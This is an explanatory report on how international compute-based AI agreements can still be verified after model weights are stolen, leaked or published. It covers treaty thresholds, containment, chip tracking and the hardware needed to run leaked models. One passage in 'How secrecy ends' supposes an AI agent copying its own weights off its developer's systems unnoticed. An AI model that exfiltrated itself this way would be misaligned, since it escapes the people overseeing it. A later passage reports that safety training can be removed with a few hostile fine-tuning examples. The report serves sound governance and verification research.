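# Verifying AI agreements after model weights have leaked or been published

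## What compute-based agreements check, and why secret weights matter to them

A compute-based agreement is a pact between states that restricts advanced AI by limiting, counting or monitoring the computer chips used for it. Researchers have proposed several such agreements because making an AI model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which other states have a fair chance of finding and watching. But a finished model is a computer file, and anyone who gets a copy can run it on far fewer chips than its developer needed to make it. The parties to an agreement therefore need to know which of their checks still work after someone has stolen, leaked or published that file.

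### Weights, training and inference

The file holds the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does. A large model has hundreds of billions or trillions of them. Their values come from training, an automated process that repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model does better at its task. The main round, pre-training, uses enormous collections of text and other data. Post-training is any later round. It includes fine-tuning, which uses a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a system scores the attempts, and the weights are adjusted to favour whatever scored well. Inference means running the trained model to produce answers or actions, and it doesn't change the weights.

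Training a model takes far more computation than running it (inference). Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A model performs roughly two operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) it processes. A model with 100 billion weights therefore uses about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, and a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is modest by current standards, equals the work of processing some five trillion tokens. Someone who steals the weights skips the training and needs only enough computation to process tokens. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they run, says that whoever takes the weights can reuse them, fine-tune them or sell access to them at negligible marginal cost.

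AI chips are easier to track than model weights, because a chip can be in only one place and has to be manufactured, shipped and powered, while a file can be copied without changing any inventory. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) base a draft treaty on this difference in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. They argue that chips suit a treaty because frontier development needs thousands of them, they are expensive and specialised, and few companies can make them. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they use computation as a proxy. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation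 needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year, which means a fixed limit on computation would allow more capable models over time. Their draft therefore restricts some AI research as well.

### Checking a state that may be cheating

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey of available checks by two MIRI researchers, defines verification as the processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. It examines how the governments of the United States and China could each check the other's compliance. Each would be checking a state that has money, engineers and intelligence services, and that may be helping its own companies to cheat. A developer's signed statement provides little assurance in that situation, so each government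 wants evidence that it has gathered itself or could confirm.

Arms control is one model for these checks. Under the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons, the two sides carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years. For AI, Scher and Thiergart imagine inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. They think such physical access can often replace more sophisticated technical tools, most of which still need years of development. An imperfect check can still be useful if it gives the other parties enough warning to react. Much therefore depends on breakout time, the time a party needs to reach the forbidden result once it decides to break the agreement.

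### The limits in the MIRI draft

The draft by Scher and colleagues has articles, definitions and numerical thresholds, which makes it possible to ask exactly what a leak would do to each of them. Its main limits are these:

- No party may carry out or permit a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- No party may carry out or permit post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Any further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training.
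- A party must report every training run above 10²² FLOP before it starts, and inspectors from the United States and China must approve the run in writing at the site.
- Every covered cluster must be in a declared data centre that is open to monitoring. A covered cluster is a group of connected AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or memory, where one H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

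The authors describe these figures as best guesses that negotiators would have to revise. The figures do fit together, though. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Working in a low-precision number format and at half their theoretical speed, they would need 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. Somebody with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could therefore reach the reporting threshold within days but would find the outright ban on training impractical to break. (By the same arithmetic the post-training cap is about ten weeks away, which matters a good deal for a leaked model.)

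All four limits apply to making or altering models, or to the chips used to do so. The draft mostly allows running existing models, and its stated aim is to preserve access to current applications. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and they concede in their notes that nobody can feasibly stop people from using the ones whose weights are public. They write that if someone trains a model that can do catastrophic harm through inference alone, governments must control inference as well as training, which would take more invasive measures than those in their draft. They treat this as a reason to stop before such a model exists.

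How much a leak damages an agreement therefore depends on what the leaked model can do without further training. The leak does little damage if the parties were content to let anyone run the model. If they meant to keep it secure, the ban on training can no longer keep the dangerous capability from whoever obtains the model, because the training has already been done. The 16-chip threshold doesn't show whether that person could run the model, because it is based mainly on how long forbidden training would take. The number of chips needed to run a particular leaked model has to be calculated separately.

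### What is in force

The MIRI draft is a proposal, and it states that the political will for it does not exist. No compute-based agreement between states appears to be in force as of early December 2026, though governments have reached agreements on other AI issues. The Council of Europe's AI convention, covered in Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*, is legally binding, but it deals with human rights and exempts national security. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. President Trump told reporters at the time that his country was "not going to be putting on brakes". VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the two countries' emergency mechanism for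 notifying each other of serious incidents was still not operational in mid-November. When the two presidents met in Shenzhen that month, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

In the United States, six companies have signed a White House accord on audits and internal controls. A former negotiator of national-security agreements with companies, writing in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, finds that nothing in it legally requires any signatory to change its behaviour. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that follow-up talks on 3 December set dates for auditors and minimum internal standards.

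The closest thing to the MIRI approach is an export rule that the US Commerce Department released on 16 November. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) describes a licence requirement that applies when a data centre anywhere in the world would give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more computing capacity than about 750 H100s provide. That is about 47 times the threshold at which a cluster must be declared under the MIRI draft. The rule covers only US exports and gives no other state a right to inspect anything, but it shows that at least one government is willing to write a computing threshold into law and count capacity across linked sites.

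### Two conditions for overseeing inference

The parties may want to control how a model is used, for instance to ensure that nobody designs weapons with it or that certain safety filters always run beside it. Scher and Thiergart set two conditions for such control. The overseers must know of every running copy of the model, and the intended oversight must apply to every copy they know of.

Oversight of a known copy is an engineering problem, if a hard one. Filters can screen what goes into the model and what comes out, and a data centre that both sides trust can run a sample of the recorded work again to see whether the operator described it truthfully. Knowing of every copy is harder in a different way, because it amounts to proving that no other copy exists. Scher and Thiergart go through four ways of getting there:

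- Security measures keep the weights inside one data centre, or a small number of them, and inspectors watch those sites closely.
- The developer encrypts the weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them. The weakness is that the chips themselves may not be secure enough.
- A small part of the model, perhaps a single layer, runs only in a monitored centre, so that nobody can use the rest without it. The authors call this speculative, and it fails if an outsider can reproduce the missing part.
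- Nearly all the world's AI chips carry controls that stop them from running the model, or that report when they do. The authors doubt that any regime could cover all the chips, and expect this route to build confidence without giving strong guarantees.

They judge containment the most promising option. If the weights have never left a few buildings, all inference happens there and on-site monitors can see all of it, whereas no one could check the whole world. Containment also requires little new technology apart from very good security, which developers have commercial reasons to want anyway. Scher and Thiergart rate its feasibility as medium and estimate that it would take one to five years to put in place. The hard part is securing the weights against insiders as well as the outsiders a company ordinarily defends against. Those insiders include the government of the country where the data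 centre stands, because other parties to the agreement need assurance that it has not secretly made a copy.

Containment also conflicts with ordinary business. *CloakLM* points out that inference has to spread over rented chips, shared data centres and sites in many regions, and that the same weights stay in use there across millions of requests. A popular model's weights are therefore exposed in many places for a long time. Keeping them in a few monitored buildings would mean giving up much of the model's reach.

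Once outsiders have a usable copy of the weights, three of the four routes fail. The guarded building no longer holds the only copy, encryption does nothing for a file that someone has already decrypted, and withholding a layer is useless against a person who has all the layers. Only the controls on chips still have any effect, because they act on the hardware that runs the model, wherever the file is. Scher and Thiergart think controlling those chips may be feasible, though very difficult, if running the model takes a large group of advanced chips (they mention more than 64). If it runs on consumer hardware, they think controlling all such hardware is probably infeasible.

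### How secrecy ends

Weights can stop being secret in four ways, and they leave the parties to an agreement in quite different positions.

A developer may publish a model's weights. Everyone then knows which file was released and when, so inspectors at least have a reference copy to compare with whatever they find later. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that after people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot take the model back and has no central point from which to observe its use. Some use remains partly visible, because networks that split inference among many volunteers' or companies' machines have an identity that someone can monitor. For a model that runs on a private consumer machine, *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern inference, finds no shared basis for monitoring.

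A state may steal the weights. It would have good reason to keep them secret, both to preserve its advantage and because showing them would reveal the theft, so the owner may never find out. But there is only one new holder, probably with a handful of sites, and a state that wants to use a large model intensively still needs many chips in one place. Chip counting therefore keeps much of its value. Trust suffers, however, because a party that has stolen nothing has no obvious way to prove it.

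The weights may also leak to the public, and the result soon resembles an open release. But the person who posts the file may have compressed or altered it and may lie about its origin, so other states may not know for some time which model it is.

Finally, an AI system might copy itself. A model working as an autonomous agent on its developer's computers could send its own weights elsewhere if it had access to them and an outside connection. Interviews and whistleblower protection are among the few tools that Scher and Thiergart consider ready for use now, but both depend on a human knowing what happened, and in this case perhaps nobody would. The copy would still need to run on someone's chips.

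Two other kinds of loss look similar but call for different responses. One is distillation, the practice of training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. In a joint advisory, three US security agencies accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models this way since at least late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). No weights change hands, so containing them would not have prevented it. But the copier still has to train its own model, and limits on training computation apply to that run as to any other.

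The other is unauthorised access. Fortune (2026) reported in April that a group had been using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to about 40 companies, apparently through an outside vendor's systems. The weights stayed on machines that Anthropic or its partners controlled, and closing the account can end this kind of access.

### Leaks so far

The best-known leak happened in early 2023. Meta had offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for them. About a week after the announcement, somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and anyone could then download them. A single recipient, or someone who had got the files from one, was enough to end Meta's control over who had the weights.

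In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model named "miqu" to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Users noticed that it behaved like the models of the French company Mistral, which gave them a good idea of its origin. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version of an older model.

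No later case is as clear. The hosting company Fireworks, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, lists datasets and "other AI-related data" among what was taken. This does not confirm that weights were stolen, but it fits the pattern of LLaMA, Mistral and Mythos, where the weak point was a recipient, customer or supplier and, as far as anyone has shown, not the developer's own systems. A containment regime that inspected only developers would miss these routes.

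The record probably also underrepresents thefts by competent states, which leave nothing to report, relative to public leaks, which anyone can see. The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence of how many thefts there have been.

### The distance between open and closed models

An agreement signed today would start with the weights of strong models already public. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested two Chinese open models on cyber tasks in July and put them four to seven months behind. President Trump claimed in September, as CBS News reported, that the United States leads China "by at least a year", but he cited no measurement, and his claim compares countries rather than open and closed models. In 2025, Scher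 and colleagues guessed that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

These lags are averages or results on particular tasks, and an open model that matches last spring's closed models on most tests may still lack the one ability that worries a government. The lags could also change if companies stop publishing their best work. Still, lags this short limit what containment can achieve. If an agreement froze training tomorrow, everything open models can already do would stay available to anyone with the hardware, and guarding the closed models would protect only their lead of a few months. If training continued and companies kept publishing at the present rate, a capability locked away in the spring would be available for public download by about autumn, even if nobody stole anything.

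## Deciding what a leak has changed

When weights get out, the parties have to go through the agreement rule by rule and ask whether the evidence of compliance depended on the weights being secret. Often it didn't, as with a camera that shows every chip still in its rack. But suppose a party claims that every use of a model passes through certain filters, and the others believe it because the model exists in only two buildings. Once there is a copy anywhere else, they have lost their reason to believe the claim, even if the filters in both buildings work perfectly.

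*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared computing is what the party says it is and checking that there is no undeclared computing, whether inside known data centres or on hidden chips. It proposes six layers of checks, from security features in the chips to whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, but only for activity that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. That scale was chosen to avoid intruding on smaller activities, and it suits rules on training, but a leaked model may need only eight chips to run. A leak therefore does little harm to checks on declared computing, but much of the undeclared computing that now matters is too small for the checks on undeclared computing to catch.

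The table applies this to six things an agreement might require a party to prove. The middle column assumes that one state has a complete, readable copy and does not share it.

| What a party must show | One state has stolen the weights | Anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Its chips are where it reported them | Intact. Inspectors count chips, not files. | Intact, for the same reason, though groups of chips too small to declare now matter more. |
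| It carries out no large training run | Intact. Making a new model takes as many chips as before. | Intact, for the same reason. |
| It carries out no forbidden post-training | Weakened. The thief has a strong model to alter at undeclared sites. | Weakened further. Everyone has one, and small alterations take very little computation. |
| Only approved models are deployed | Weakened. Inspectors can check declared sites, but the thief can run its copy elsewhere. | Lost outside declared sites. Inside them, the check becomes easier. |
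| Safeguards run during all inference | Lost. They still cover the owner's copies, but not the thief's. | Lost, except at declared sites. |
| Evaluation results describe the model in use | Weakened. They hold for the owner's file, but the thief may have changed its copy. | Weakened. Anyone can repeat the tests, but the results cover only the file tested. |

"Intact" means that the evidence still proves what it proved before, but the rule may achieve less. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, points out that a model able to do AI research could find more efficient training methods through inference alone. Restrictions on human researchers would then be far less effective, and developers might be able to train a dangerous model without exceeding the training limit. Inspectors could still correctly confirm that everyone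 was within the limit, even as it protected the parties less and less.

The entries on safeguards are harsh because anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards built into the model and any filters around it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten hostile training examples compromised a model's safety training at a cost of less than $0.20. The researchers also did this to a closed model, through its developer's paid fine-tuning service. Safety training is therefore vulnerable even without a leak, but a developer can close a fine-tuning service, whereas it cannot recall leaked weights.

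The situation in the middle column may also be temporary. Barnett thinks that authorities might be able to stop further spread if only a limited group has the weights, but that it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had copied them again. The thief cannot reliably undo the theft either, since ordinary training already leaves many copies and saved versions of a model on many chips. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem, so even a thief that had deleted every copy might be unable to convince anyone. It would be prudent to plan for the situation in the right-hand column.

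### What exactly got out

Scher and Thiergart describe four ways to know about every running copy of a model. Only one of them, controls on chips, still works after a complete, readable copy has leaked. Some leaked copies will be incomplete or unreadable, so investigators need to find out early what form the weights were in.

If the developer had encrypted the weights, each approved chip holds a private key, and only that key can unlock the file prepared for that chip. Someone who copies the locked file from a storage server can't use it, and the agreement can carry on as before, unless they also extract the key from the chip and decrypt the weights. Scher and Thiergart think that chips would need substantial hardening to resist physical attacks of this kind. News that only encrypted files are missing is therefore reassuring if an outsider took them over a network, but much less so if the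 suspect is the state where the data centre stands, which can get physical access to the chips at any time.

If one layer of the model ran only at a central, monitored site, a thief who has all the other layers may still be unable to use them. The thief could try to train a replacement for the missing layer. Nobody seems to know how much computation that would take for a large model, but presumably it is far less than the original training, since the other layers are already trained. Even before a leak, the arrangement makes it hard to monitor how the model is used, because the central site mainly receives the numbers that pass between layers and cannot easily read what the user asked. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the outlying sites also send in all their text, and that the central site run a small sample of it through the full model to check that it matches the numbers.

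Once one readable copy of a model's weights has leaked, containment fails for that model. The developer's other models and later versions of the leaked one are still worth guarding. A state that had stolen the weights could admit it and put its copy under inspection, which would restore containment with one extra site if the state had no other copies. The other parties could not confirm that, just as they could not confirm that a state had deleted every copy.

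Restrictions on nearly all AI chips would still help, but Scher and Thiergart estimate that putting them in place would take two to six years, so parties that start after a leak would wait that long for any protection. They also distinguish hardware that can run a model at all from hardware that can run it efficiently. If consumer machines can run the model only very slowly, restrictions on data-centre chips alone could still be effective.

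### What becomes easier

A public leak also makes verification easier in one way, because much of the difficulty in verifying AI comes from having to check a rival's model without being allowed to see it. Baker and colleagues see much of the problem as identifying which models, data and code a party used, so that others can run tests on them. Several of their proposals use devices that both sides have vetted or computing clusters that both sides guard, and a main purpose of these is to keep inspectors from stealing what they inspect. Once the weights are public, these devices and clusters have less to protect.

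The verifier can keep a reference copy of the weights and compare its hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, with the hash of the file an operator has loaded. If the hashes match, the files are the same. The verifier can't conclude much from a mismatch, because the hash changes whether someone has altered a single weight or harmlessly converted the file to another number format.

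The verifier can also test the model itself. Scher and Thiergart list three difficulties in checking another country's evaluations: confirming that the right model is being tested, keeping the process secure for both sides, and designing good tests. Public weights largely solve the first two, because the verifier can run the tests in its own facilities, where the developer can't see the questions or interfere. Good tests may also require repeated experiments and some fine-tuning to find out what other people could get the model to do. This takes direct access to the weights, which a developer would otherwise be very reluctant to give. The tests themselves are no better than before, and the science behind them is still young.

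Replay, the re-running of recorded work, benefits most from public weights because the verifier can do it on its own chips. If the weights are secret, replay needs a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the model, which Scher and Thiergart estimate would take one to six years to build. Checks on a site's total activity also benefit. Cankaya (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, proposes a device that records a hash of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre, so that the verifier can later ask the operator to show that its declared work accounts for the traffic. If the declared model is public, the verifier could presumably reproduce some of that work without the operator's help.

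These gains have limits. The recorded work contains users' questions and documents, which remain private after the leak, so replaying real conversations still requires some protected arrangement. A company that has fine-tuned a public model has new weights to protect. And a file of weights doesn't include the training data or code, so having the finished model does little to help a verifier confirm that a developer stayed below a limit on training computation.

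Hardly any of this applies when a single state has stolen the weights. The owner still wants to keep them from everyone else, including most of the inspectors. It could give a copy to a verification body, but that would add another place from which the weights could leak.

### The hardware one copy needs

Barnett writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. Memory usually sets the minimum, because the machine has to hold all the weights while it works. The amount is simple to calculate:

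memory in GB = billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, but they can round the weights to 8 or 4 bits, usually with some loss of quality. A model with a trillion weights takes 2,000 GB at 16 bits, 1,000 GB at 8 and 500 GB at 4. An H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, so storing the weights alone takes 25, 13 or 7 chips.

The MIRI draft's declaration threshold of 16 H100s amounts to 1,280 GB of memory. Scher and colleagues chose the memory limit to hinder secret training spread across several small clusters, not to stop anyone from running a model. A trillion-weight model stored at 8 or 4 bits per weight fits on hardware that nobody has to declare.

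Some models are now too big for that. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights that came close to the best models when it appeared, and whose developer, Moonshot AI, planned to publish the weights. At 4 bits it takes 1,400 GB, which is just over the limit. Rounding the weights to 3 bits would bring it under the limit but might reduce its quality.

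| Model | Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | 80 GB chips | Weights fit below 1,280 GB? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion weights | 16 | 2,000 GB | 25 | No |
| 1 trillion weights | 8 | 1,000 GB | 13 | Yes |
| 1 trillion weights | 4 | 500 GB | 7 | Yes |
| 2.8 trillion weights | 4 | 1,400 GB | 18 | No |
| 2.8 trillion weights | 3 | 1,050 GB | 14 | Yes |
| 27 billion weights | 4 | 13.5 GB | 1 | Yes |

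These are minimums, because the machine also needs working memory, chiefly for a record of the text it is processing. The record grows with the length of the text and the number of users. *The GPU Needs an Operating System* (2026) reports that the company OpenInfer ran Kimi-K2-Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model whose 4-bit file takes 554 GB, on eight Nvidia workstation cards with 96 GB each. Spread evenly, the weights take about 69 GB per card and leave 27 GB for everything else. Some ways of dividing the work did not fit. One left no room for the record, and another would have needed about 88 GiB per card for the weights alone. But the model did run on this machine, which had 768 GB in total. Even if each card counted as a full H100, eight of them would be half the draft's limit.

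A single chip can be enough to run a large model if it can also use ordinary computer memory. Many large models consist mostly of "experts", blocks of weights of which only a few are active for each token. DeepSeek R1, for example, has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion at a time. The inactive ones can be kept in slower, cheaper memory. *React-ing to Grace Hopper 200* (2026) describes a weekend experiment that ran five open models this way on one Nvidia GH200, including compressed versions of Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The GH200 combines a chip of roughly H100 speed and 96 GB of fast memory with 480 GB of ordinary memory. The models worked as coding assistants for someone on a laptop elsewhere. Under the draft, that machine counts as about one of the 16 H100-equivalents permitted.

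The draft's main unit, computing speed, is therefore a poor guide to who can run a leaked model. In OpenInfer's measurements, four of the workstation cards served Qwen3.5-397B, a model with 397 billion weights, at about the highest rate they could sustain, yet the circuits that do most of the arithmetic were active only about 7% of the time. A limit on computing speed could be lowered a long way before it hindered such a user.

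Lowering the memory limit would help somewhat more. Scher and colleagues say the threshold may have to drop to 8 H100-equivalents, which would mean 640 GB. The eight-card machine would then have to be declared. But the 554 GB file would still just fit under the limit, and the GH200 would remain well below it.

### Smaller models and slower machines

Models with fewer than a trillion weights can run on quite ordinary hardware. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash on two rented B200 chips with 180 GB each. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a guide for small businesses, measured 888.8 tokens a second from one RTX 5090, a gaming card, when it answered 16 requests at once with a model compressed to 4 bits. In a related test with the open model GPT-OSS-20B, the card drew 495 watts, too little for anyone to detect from a power bill.

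Older chips can run models too. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s, a data-centre chip from 2017, priced at $60 each in the paper's title. The cluster processed about 224,000 tokens a second with a model of 8 billion weights, on work that was mostly reading long inputs, and it could also serve a model of 70 billion. At Nvidia's top rating for the V100, 125 trillion operations a second, the 128 chips equal slightly more than 16 H100s, so the MIRI draft would require their owner to declare them. The draft's argument that private individuals will rarely reach this limit is based partly on 16 H100s costing about $500,000, but 128 V100s at $60 each cost under $8,000, excluding servers.

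The slowest case needs no AI chip. *Capacity over TFLOPS* (2026) reports running a 27-billion-weight model at 4 bits on the CPUs of two consumer machines, a 2022 desktop part and a 2018 laptop part. The newer machine took 18 seconds to produce its first token and then generated 2.36 tokens a second, while the older one took 85 seconds and then generated 0.62 a second. A thousand-word answer (some 1,300 tokens) would take about nine minutes on the newer machine and 35 on the older one. The paper recommends such machines for overnight work.

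Whether a dangerous model can run on hardware like this depends partly on how well it works after being shrunk. Compression takes little compute and, as with the leaked Mistral model, may already have happened by the time the file appears. Distillation into a smaller model can reduce the size much further, though a large enough run would come under the limits on training. Anyone with the weights can generate as many answers for distillation as their chips allow, without a company monitoring their account. Either method may remove the ability that worried the parties, or it may remove general knowledge and leave that ability intact. A verifier with a reference copy can check by making and testing compressed versions too, and should do so before anyone decides which machines matter.

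### How many copies could run unseen

The parties can estimate how many copies of a leaked model could run undetected by dividing the number of suitable unmonitored chips by the number each copy needs. A trillion-weight model stored at 4 bits needs roughly eight chips, including space for its working memory, so if 100,000 suitable chips were unmonitored, they could run 12,500 copies. At 16 bits, each copy would need 25 chips, and the same chips could run 4,000 copies. If a distilled version fitted on one chip, they could run 100,000.

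The 100,000 is only an illustration. No public count of unmonitored AI chips appears to exist, and smuggled chips are hard to count, but one case gives a sense of scale. Gomes reports that US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $31,000 per H100, the price implied by the MIRI draft, $160 million would buy about 5,000 chips, enough to run roughly 640 copies at eight chips each. The true number was probably lower because H200s cost more, but this was only one network over a few months.

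Much of the unmonitored stock would also be legal, since the draft lets anyone keep a group of chips below the limit. Scher and colleagues don't expect many H100-class chips to remain unaccounted for after the parties have catalogued every larger cluster, but they concede that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. The remaining chips could therefore be few but very hard to find. An estimate made before the parties have counted their chips should probably be a range with stated assumptions, and the parties should redo it as the count improves.

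The division overstates the number of copies to the extent that chips sit alone or in groups without fast connections, or are busy with other work. It understates the number by leaving out gaming cards, old data-centre chips and ordinary servers with a lot of memory. It also doesn't measure how much each copy can do. OpenInfer's four cards running Qwen3.5-397B completed 97.2% of calls on time at 72 requests an hour, and 91.5% when the rate rose to 90 an hour. A copy on cheap hardware may thus serve a few users willing to wait or a handful of automated agents, while the same weights in a large data centre serve thousands of people.

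### How many copies a harm needs

One copy of the weights is enough for some harms. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect the open release of highly capable models to drastically increase the risk from malicious actors. Their example is help with biological weapons, which they consider much easier to use than to defend against. Someone who wants that help needs a limited number of good answers and may have months to collect them, so a wait of 35 minutes per answer is no obstacle. The risk depends on whether a model that fits on the machine contains enough knowledge to help.

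Harms of this sort also undermine an argument for imperfect monitoring. Scher and Thiergart think that filters on a model's inputs and outputs can miss a good deal and still work, because an effective violation will probably take many queries and catching even one would expose it. That is reasonable for a state programme, but much less so for a person who asks twenty questions, because the filters have far fewer chances to catch one.

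Other harms grow with the amount of computing used. A state that uses a leaked model for mass surveillance, or to do the work of thousands of AI researchers, needs many copies running continuously. Some dangerous abilities may also appear only when a model works on each problem for a very long time. Barnett notes that if this takes enough computation, it may be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already watch. Cyberattacks probably fall in between, since finding a serious flaw in well-defended software may take many attempts but using it takes few.

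How much a reduction in unmonitored chips helps therefore depends on what the leaked model would be used for. Cutting the number of copies those chips could run from 12,500 to 125 does little to keep a weapon design from someone determined to get it, but it would leave a secret AI research programme with a hundredth as many copies to do its research.

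## Finding the chips and keeping them counted

The more chips the parties fail to count, the more copies of a leaked model can run undetected. Counting chips doesn't require access to anyone's weights, so a leak doesn't weaken the method. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the control of chips into three tasks: bringing every new chip under monitoring as it leaves the factory, finding the chips that already exist, and preventing forbidden uses of monitored chips. If no new chip ever escaped monitoring, the parties would have to search for existing ones only once, when the agreement begins.

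Scher and colleagues argue against skipping the search for older chips, even though new production soon outnumbers them, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world total. Leaked weights strengthen this argument, since even chips from 2017 can run a trained model.

### From declaration to destruction

Article V of the MIRI draft gives each party 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find all its covered clusters, move them into declared data centres and submit a register. For each cluster, the register must list the location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The party must update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights, and a party may not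 scatter its chips over so many sites that nobody can monitor them all.

An appendix to the same draft has a slower timetable than the 120 days in the article. Authorities would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, and would spend the next two years on clusters of between 16 and 100. The difference hardly matters for a ban on large training runs, because small clusters train slowly. But a cluster of 16 to 100 chips is about the right size for running a large leaked model, and two years looks like the more realistic estimate of how long those clusters would take to find.

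A declaration contains only what a party chooses to disclose, so the other parties need to compare it with other evidence, most obviously sales records. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them, three firms make the fast memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need. The draft would have monitors follow each new chip from fabrication through packaging, testing and assembly to installation in a declared data centre. Any factory where they can't do this would have to stop making AI chips, and the parties could cap annual production to prevent stockpiling. For older chips, investigators would go through several years of records from chip makers and server companies.

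A sales record shows who bought a chip but not where it is now, so chips become hard to trace once they are resold or bought through a shell company. Foreign records also don't cover China's own growing supply chain. A secret factory for advanced chips is less of a worry for now, because Koopmanschap and Barten think the size and complexity of such a factory rule it out for the next few years.

Inspectors then count the chips in each declared data centre, check them against the register, and leave cameras and seals so that they don't have to stay. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites, already works this way, using more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals. Baker and colleagues suggest that checks could also ensure that nobody builds a data centre with hidden rooms for undeclared chips. These measures are well understood, but they cover only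 buildings that inspectors know about. A dead or fake chip may also look like a working one, so inspectors would presumably have to test a sample.

A party that wants to move chips must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval from the agreement's technical body, whose inspectors may watch the move. Under the draft, the default is approval for sales between parties and refusal for sales to anyone else. Theft in transit remains possible, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that it becomes easier the fewer chips a violator needs. The notice rule covers any planned transfer of AI chips, but the commentary calls only for "reasonable effort" in monitoring sales and does not require formal registration of loose chips outside covered clusters. Drafters worried about leaked weights would have to resolve this ambiguity, because someone who holds the weights may need only a handful of loose chips.

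A chip leaves the register only when its destruction is certified. The draft counts a broken or surplus chip as working until it is destroyed under supervision, and forbids salvaging parts without permission. Otherwise an owner could write off chips as broken and have them repaired elsewhere. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price and monitor the repair trade. Chips that owners threw away before the agreement will have no certificate, so the register will be incomplete from the start, and nobody will be able to fully correct it.

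### Chips that report where they are

Much of this work would be easier if chips could prove their location. In the scheme that Scher and Thiergart describe, servers at known places around the world contact a chip and time its reply, which the chip signs with a private key that no other device holds. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,500 kilometres away, and using several servers can narrow down the area. Nobody has to enter the building, and the owner reveals only a rough location. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, adds that if a large number of chips stopped replying, that would itself alert the authorities.

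Someone who extracts the key from a chip can defeat the location check by having another device answer from the approved site while the chip works somewhere else. Scher and colleagues expect that mechanisms able to withstand a state cheating in secret would take two to five years to develop, and another year or two to fit to existing chips, provided the parties already know where those chips are. A firmware update could provide a weaker version sooner, but owners could decline to install it. The signal shows where a chip is, but not which model it is running.

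### Chips or buildings

The alternative to tracking chips is to look for the buildings that house them. Scher and Thiergart consider this less reliable against a state. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 MW, as much as some 5,500 American homes. They think this is too little to stand out, and that a state that already had the chips could probably hide many such sites and make them work together. By the estimate they use, computing per watt improves about 1.6-fold each year, which would cut the power needed for the same work to roughly 2.3 MW after two years.

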